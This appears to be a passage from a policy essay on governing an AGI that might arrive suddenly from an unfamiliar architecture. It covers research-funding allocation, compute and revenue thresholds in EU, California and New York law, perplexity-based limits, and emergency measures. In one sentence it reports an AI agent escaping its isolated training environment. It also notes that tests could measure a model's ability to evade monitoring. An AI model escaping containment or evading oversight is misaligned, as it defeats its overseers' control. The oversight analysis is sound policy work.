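A funder with 100 researchers has to decide how many should prepare for a sudden arrival from an unknown architecture. All the numbers below are illustrative:

- The sudden scenario has probability p = 10 percent, and the gradual one has 90 percent.
- In the gradual scenario, warnings will attract other people and AI will help, which adds work equal to that of G = 400 of today's researchers.
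- In the sudden scenario, no such help arrives, but some ordinary safety research carries over. This is worth as much as C = 5 researchers who knew the architecture.
- Each researcher assigned to the sudden scenario is worth only d = 1/4 of one who knew the architecture.

As in Cotton-Barratt's model, each doubling of useful work adds the same chance of success. If x researchers work on the sudden scenario, the funder wants to maximise

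(1 − p) × ln(G + 100 − x) + p × ln(C + dx)

The best split is the one where moving one more researcher in either direction gains nothing. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = p × (100 + G + C/d) − C/d

With the numbers above, C/d is 20, so

x = 0.1 × 520 − 20 = 32

The funder should assign 32 researchers to the sudden scenario, even though it has only a 10 percent chance and three quarters of their effort will be lost. Moving them reduces useful work in the gradual scenario from 500 to 468, about 6 percent, but raises it in the sudden scenario from 5 to 13.

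| Change to one number | Researchers on the sudden scenario |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| Chance of the sudden scenario is 5% | 6 |
| Chance of the sudden scenario is 20% | 84 |
| Each researcher there is worth 1/10 | 5 |
| Each researcher there is worth 1/2 | 41 |
| Later help in the gradual scenario equals 100 researchers | 2 |
| Later help in the gradual scenario equals 900 researchers | 82 |
| Nothing carries over from ordinary safety research | 50 |
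| Ordinary safety research carries over as much as 20 researchers' work | 0 |
| Success matters twice as much in the sudden scenario | 75 |

The best split of researchers depends less on the discount for not knowing the architecture than on how much ordinary safety research carries over to an unfamiliar AI. If nothing carries over, the discount has no effect on the best split, because ln(dx) = ln(d) + ln(x), and ln(d) is the same however many researchers the funder assigns. Poor information makes all the work on the sudden scenario less likely to succeed, but it doesn't change how much better 20 researchers are than 10. If ordinary safety research already provides a good deal of protection against an unfamiliar AI, specialists who can only guess at its design add little.

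These results depend on the assumption about diminishing returns. If every researcher added the same amount regardless of team size, the funder would compare 0.9 with 0.1 × 1/4 and assign everyone to the gradual scenario. If the sudden scenario required a team of at least 30 to achieve anything, assigning 6 would be a waste. The funder should also watch what others do, since they may respond by moving their researchers the other way.

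Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against AGI arriving early, and may even be betting on it. The podcaster Robert Wiblin reports that when he interviewed Ord in August 2026, Ord agreed that work aimed at early arrival has special advantages but still wanted a balanced portfolio. But most of that hedging is against LLMs becoming AGI soon, which is a different danger from an unknown architecture. If people choose their work by what they expect, Byrnes's estimate of opinion in the field implies that fewer than 5 in 100 are preparing for anything but smooth progress from LLMs. In this example, that share would be about right if the sudden scenario had a 5 percent chance, or if nine tenths of the work were wasted because the architecture was unknown. It would be far too small if the scenario had a 10 percent chance and three quarters of the work were wasted.

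## Governing AI whose architecture is unknown

A law on advanced AI has to specify which developers it covers. Legislators wrote current laws with LLMs in mind, and the most capable LLMs come from enormous training runs at rich companies. An AGI with an unfamiliar architecture might involve neither an enormous training run nor a rich company.

### Which developers the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties, such as testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk", which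 the Commission says includes the risk of losing control over the model.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026, defines this stricter group by "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

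California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its main requirement, publishing a safety framework, applies only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely adopts California's definitions. American export controls on AI chips depend on how powerful the chip is and who wants to buy or use it.

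| Rule | Trigger | Can officials change it without a new law? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stricter duties | High capability, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; for the main duty, also $500 million in revenue | No, but a state department recommends changes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $500 million in revenue and 10²⁶ operations | No |
| US chip export controls | The chip's performance, its destination and the customer | Yes |

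The European Commission changes its thresholds by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make the thresholds outdated. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the Commission could also introduce new thresholds.

Even a change within LLMs can undermine such rules. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that companies were turning to reasoning models while most governments were assuming that better AI would come from ever larger pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

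Revenue is a particularly poor trigger for regulating a new architecture. LeCun's AMI Labs, which doesn't plan to have revenue, could pay for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and still have only California's lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that laws instead cover developers that spend heavily on AI research. This would include AMI Labs, but not a firm that spends little.

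### A ten-person firm with no revenue

Suppose a new ten-person firm in San Francisco that sells nothing trains an AGI with a new architecture on rented chips. The table shows the cost of training runs of different sizes at $2 per H100-hour, and the threshold that a run just above each size would pass.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rent | Threshold passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²², Byrnes's guess | $28,000 | None |
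| 10²³ | $140,000 | EU rule of thumb for general-purpose models |
| 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | No further one |
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | EU presumption of systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ | $140 million | California and New York |
| 10²⁷, Greenblatt's inefficient first version | $1.4 billion | No further one |

If the run takes between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it is at least a hundred times below the threshold in California's SB 53, so the firm doesn't have to publish a safety framework or report an incident, and the law's whistleblower protections don't cover its staff. New York's law doesn't apply either, and export controls don't stop an American firm from renting chips at home.

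The European rules are broader, because a model below 10²³ FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks, as an AGI could. But the Act's definition, which SpringLex's *Annex XIII* reproduces, excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include using a model internally to provide a service to other people. The ten people provide no service to others, so the Act doesn't yet cover them.

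If the developers release the AGI in Europe, the EU AI Act's basic duties apply at once, and the Commission could designate it as a systemic risk. The first three criteria for designation in SpringLex's copy of the annex are the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the training compute, and a very efficient AGI might score low on all three. It would also score low on number of users on its first day. The Commission would have to rely on the remaining criteria, which include the system's test results and the tools it can use.

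No government would learn about the AGI through these rules before its release. The cloud company would know that a startup had rented a few chips for some weeks, or a thousand for a month, but such rentals are ordinary. Specialists might notice if the firm published its early results. Otherwise, outsiders would probably find out when the firm announced the AGI, an employee talked or something went wrong. By contrast, the developer of a large LLM must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be before training is finished.

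The Commission would have to cut its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by a factor of 500 to reach Byrnes's guess. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models at the 10²³ level and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack. The Commission has so far moved in the other direction, raising its rule of thumb for general-purpose models from 10²² FLOP in the draft guidelines to 10²³ in the final version, according to the law firm Freshfields. A run of 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000, so strict duties at that level would fall on university groups and hobbyists, and officials would have to pick out one dangerous experiment from a great many harmless ones.

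### A limit measured by text prediction

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure other than compute for comparing AI models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a system to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki wants companies to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

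If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, ... pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next in a text, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they have reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI. He predicts that transformative new abilities will appear at a log-perplexity between about 0.68 and 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Lower log-perplexity is better, and a model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/2 has a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69.

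Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose evolving limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, and they want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

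Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but finds three drawbacks in using prediction as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises them:

- It misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, but Anthropic rates their overall ability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but rates lower, at 137 against 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
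- A company could make the score worse without making the model weaker.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

Other evidence supports his complaint about reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) examines 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress.

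Log-perplexity can still be informative. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's figures to show that the company's log-perplexity has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, which outsiders would not otherwise have known. But comparisons between companies can mislead, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its tokens add up to −1,400 for each model. A model that divides the passage into 2,000 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.70, while one that divides it into 2,800 has 0.50. Dividing by the number of characters instead solves this problem.

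No such correction would make the measure work for a system that doesn't predict text. AlphaGo Zero gives probabilities to moves in Go, not to words, so it has no perplexity on text. LeCun's JEPA makes predictions, but not about words, so its errors aren't comparable with an LLM's. A brain-like AGI that could read might be able to guess the next word if asked, but people are bad at this. When Redwood Research tested people in 2022, they did worse than even quite small language models. An AGI that learned as people do might therefore score worse than an LLM from 2020, even if it could found companies by itself.

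Altman and Brockman's two principles would still make sense for such a system because they refer to ability and safeguards, not text. The measures Kaplan wants to add would also make sense: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The larger problem is that these proposals are for companies that agree to take part, which the ten people in San Francisco haven't done.

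A limit on pretraining might even make a later jump bigger. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays Anthropic's concern that companies waiting at such a limit could use the time to find better training methods. A commenter on Davidmanheim's post similarly objects that algorithmic progress would accumulate while companies held back from using it. Lorica also reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, perhaps as early as 2027. If one of them replaced text prediction, his own yardstick would become obsolete.

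### Byrnes's case against relying on regulation

Byrnes expects existing efforts to regulate AGI to help only slightly. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that once people know the new paradigm, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks it would be only marginally helpful for governments to know the location of every giant data centre and what code it runs. He also thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who play with toy models and publish the results that discussing it is a waste of time.

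He also worries about campaigns to pause AI, because most of them are about LLMs. The researchers he fears most don't like LLMs either, and can present their work as the safe alternative. Almost all the ones he can think of already describe their work with words like "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He thinks they are sincere but mistaken, and that they will persuade their colleagues and regulators. LeCun, for instance, has long argued that the kind of AI he favors would be safer than LLMs because its designers could build objectives into it.

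This shows that the researchers could exploit such campaigns, but not that the campaigns have sped up their work. Investors were already putting billions into alternatives because they thought LLMs might hit a limit. A campaign that made all AI research less respectable, or chips harder to get, could slow the alternatives too. The effect probably depends on what campaigners ask for. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and the ban would apply to any architecture. Byrnes supports public education about AI risk that isn't focused on LLMs, partly because it helps safety research.

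His pessimism about regulation depends on his estimate of training compute. If Greenblatt is right that the first version will need around 10²⁷ FLOP, its developer will pass every threshold in the table. Governments would then know about the training run, if the laws covered developers without revenue, but they would have limited time to act. If the new algorithm became ten times as efficient each year, for example, the same AGI would take less than 10²⁵ FLOP after two years and less than 10²³ after four. Compute thresholds are worth keeping for this case, even though they do nothing about a system that needs little training compute from the start.

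### Restricting research on algorithms

If a dangerous system could be small from the start, a government trying to prevent it would have to restrict ideas as well as chips. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would do both. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require countries to monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a monitored facility. But 16 H100s could perform the 2 × 10²² operations of Byrnes's guess in about five weeks, so a developer willing to break the rules could do so on unmonitored chips.

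The draft also bans some research on algorithms, which it admits is "controversial and normally a bad idea". It justifies the ban by arguing that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, which weakens any fixed cap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the fall would be slower under a cap, because much past progress came from scale-dependent improvements. Using an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP.

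Others think the threefold rate is much too low. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after pretraining. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP will fit under a cap of 10²⁴ after ln(100) ÷ ln(r) years:

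- 60-fold a year: 1.1 years
- 16-fold a year: 1.7 years
- threefold a year: 4.2 years
- doubling every 13 months: 7.2 years

The faster rates come from a period when companies were rapidly increasing their compute, so they probably overstate the rate under a cap. Forethought concludes that a cap would last longer than people thought, and that a ban on research is therefore less necessary.

This conclusion doesn't apply to a new architecture. Forethought attributes almost all of the progress at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP to one step, the change from the LSTM to the transformer. A cap slows the many improvements that depend on scale, but it wouldn't prevent the discovery of a design that works well with little compute. If the design's advantage only appears with a lot of compute, a cap would help because researchers might overlook the design for longer.

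Forethought is also sceptical of the opposite policy, letting compute grow while holding back algorithms. It cites *AI 2040*, which proposes raising the largest training runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought argues that good ideas become more obvious as compute grows. If the transformer had not been invented until now, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. More compute might also allow kinds of improvement that nobody could have found before.

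Restricting research would hold back a lot of useful work. Scientists have successfully restricted a narrow class of experiments before. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop some kinds of work with recombinant DNA, and researchers generally complied until a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety rules the next year. Those biologists could describe the experiments that worried them, but nobody can describe an undiscovered architecture, so a ban broad enough to include it would also affect neuroscience, statistics and robotics. It might even affect safety research, such as Byrnes's study of the brain's drives. In the United States it would also face constitutional objections, because a federal court ruled in 1996 that computer source code is protected speech.

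A ban on publishing would also remove a source of warning. If the researchers in Byrnes's scenario stopped posting their results, specialists elsewhere could no longer follow their progress, and nobody could criticise the work's safety. Less drastically, funders could decline to pay for attempts to copy the cortex's learning algorithm, and researchers who found something alarming could show it to a government institute before publishing it. These steps would delay only people willing to cooperate, but in a field this small, most people might be willing.

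### Measures that work for any design

A law could apply to any developer whose system passes certain tests, whatever its size, revenue or training method. The EU's definition of "high impact capabilities" is already close to this, since compute is only a basis for presuming that a model has them. The tests would have to measure what a system can do, such as completing a long software project alone or breaking into a well-defended network, because a new kind of AI might be capable of such things and still do badly on written questions. A small firm might never run the tests, so a public institute would have to offer them cheaply or for free. Even then, a system that learned quickly could fail every test in one round and pass them all in the next.

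Incident reporting works if small accidents come before large ones, as they have with LLMs. Constantin recounts that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was training it. But the reporting deadlines suit slow developments. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and New York gives them 72 hours. In Byrnes's most extreme case, the takeoff would be over within a week.

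Protection for whistleblowers would be cheap to extend to everyone who works on AI. General laws mostly protect people who report something illegal or an unsafe workplace, and training a dangerous AGI on a few chips may be neither. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers across the United States who report dangers to the public, without a compute threshold. It would help less in a small firm, which has fewer people who might speak up. If each employee independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting a danger, the chance that at least one of them does is

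- with 10 employees: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent
- with 100 employees: 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent

A government could also employ a few specialists to look for early signs of a new paradigm. One sign would be a system that needs far less compute than the trend predicts. MIRI's post expects the compute required for a given ability to fall about 20-fold in the next year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 2 and 200. Byrnes's AGI would outdo Grok 4 with 25,000 times less compute, which is far outside that range. But by then the AGI would already exist, so the specialists would need earlier signs:

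- a small model whose performance improves unusually steeply with compute
- a simulation of the cortex that does something useful
- a system that keeps learning for months without losing what it knew
- a group that suddenly stops publishing after a promising result

Each of these signs will produce false alarms, and none is certain to appear. The specialists would therefore need the authority to visit a laboratory and ask questions, but not to shut it down based on one graph.

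General resilience means making society harder to damage, whatever the cause. Secure software, power grids that can run without the internet, and protection against pandemics would be useful even if AGI never came. They might also slow a hostile AGI, but Byrnes doubts they would stop one. He expects AGIs to be able to manage without people almost as soon as they exist, partly because there will already be enough chips for hundreds of millions of AGIs. He therefore doesn't share the common view that an AI wouldn't kill people because it would need them to run power stations and chip factories.

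### What governments have planned

The closest thing to official planning for an unknown architecture is in American defence law. The defence budget act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study what rival countries are doing, and propose how the department should adopt and control systems more advanced than any that exist. The law mentions today's leading models as well as cognitive science and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain in hardware. The committee's report to Congress is due at the end of January 2027.

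This mandate is sensible, but the committee advises one department about its own policies and has no authority over private laboratories. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to include AI in their cyberattack response plans. China's revised national emergency plan, published the same year, also covers AI risks. Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that AI companies reached an accord with the White House to establish safety standards. These measures address failures of AI already in use, or companies that governments already know about.

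A government preparing for AGI to arrive suddenly would need to authorise someone in advance to respond if a small team reported that its system had begun to outthink them. That person would arrange for experts to examine the system within hours and decide whether to disconnect its chips. Cloud companies would need a procedure for verifying and carrying out such an order. Governments would also need a way to tell each other what had happened, so that none mistook the emergency for an attack or a bid for military advantage. Officials could practise all of this with a fictional system, since none of it depends on the architecture.

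### Choosing measures for both kinds of arrival

| Measure | If LLMs become AGI gradually | If a small group finds AGI suddenly | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Useful if updated often | Useful only if the first version is inefficient | Low at high thresholds |
| Text-prediction limit | Some use | None for systems that don't predict text | Slower progress for those who comply |
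| Tests for developers of any size | Useful | Useful if someone runs them in time | A burden on small firms |
| Incident reporting | Useful | Useful if small accidents come first | Low |
| Whistleblower protection for all AI workers | Useful | One of the few sources of early warning | Very low |
| Specialists watching for new paradigms | Some use | Useful if researchers publish | Salaries and false alarms |
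| Emergency plans | Useful | Useful if takeoff lasts more than a few days | Low |
| General resilience | Useful | May gain some time | High, but worth much of it anyway |
| Limits on algorithm research | May slow progress | Might delay the discovery | Very high |

Whistleblower protection, emergency plans and a small team of specialists are the easiest measures to justify, because together they would cost little and they don't require anyone to know whether Byrnes is right. Tests for all developers are also worth having if a public institute pays for them. Limits on algorithm research are much harder to defend while the evidence for a small, sudden AGI is this thin. That could change if somebody demonstrated a design that learned far more efficiently than LLMs on a small budget.

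The value of nearly all these measures depends on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts two years, even a slow government could find the laboratory, bring in outside experts and negotiate with other countries. If it lasts a few months, the government could use only the powers and plans it already had. If it happens within a single week-long training run, officials would probably hear of it too late to do anything, and safety would depend on what the developers had done before the run.
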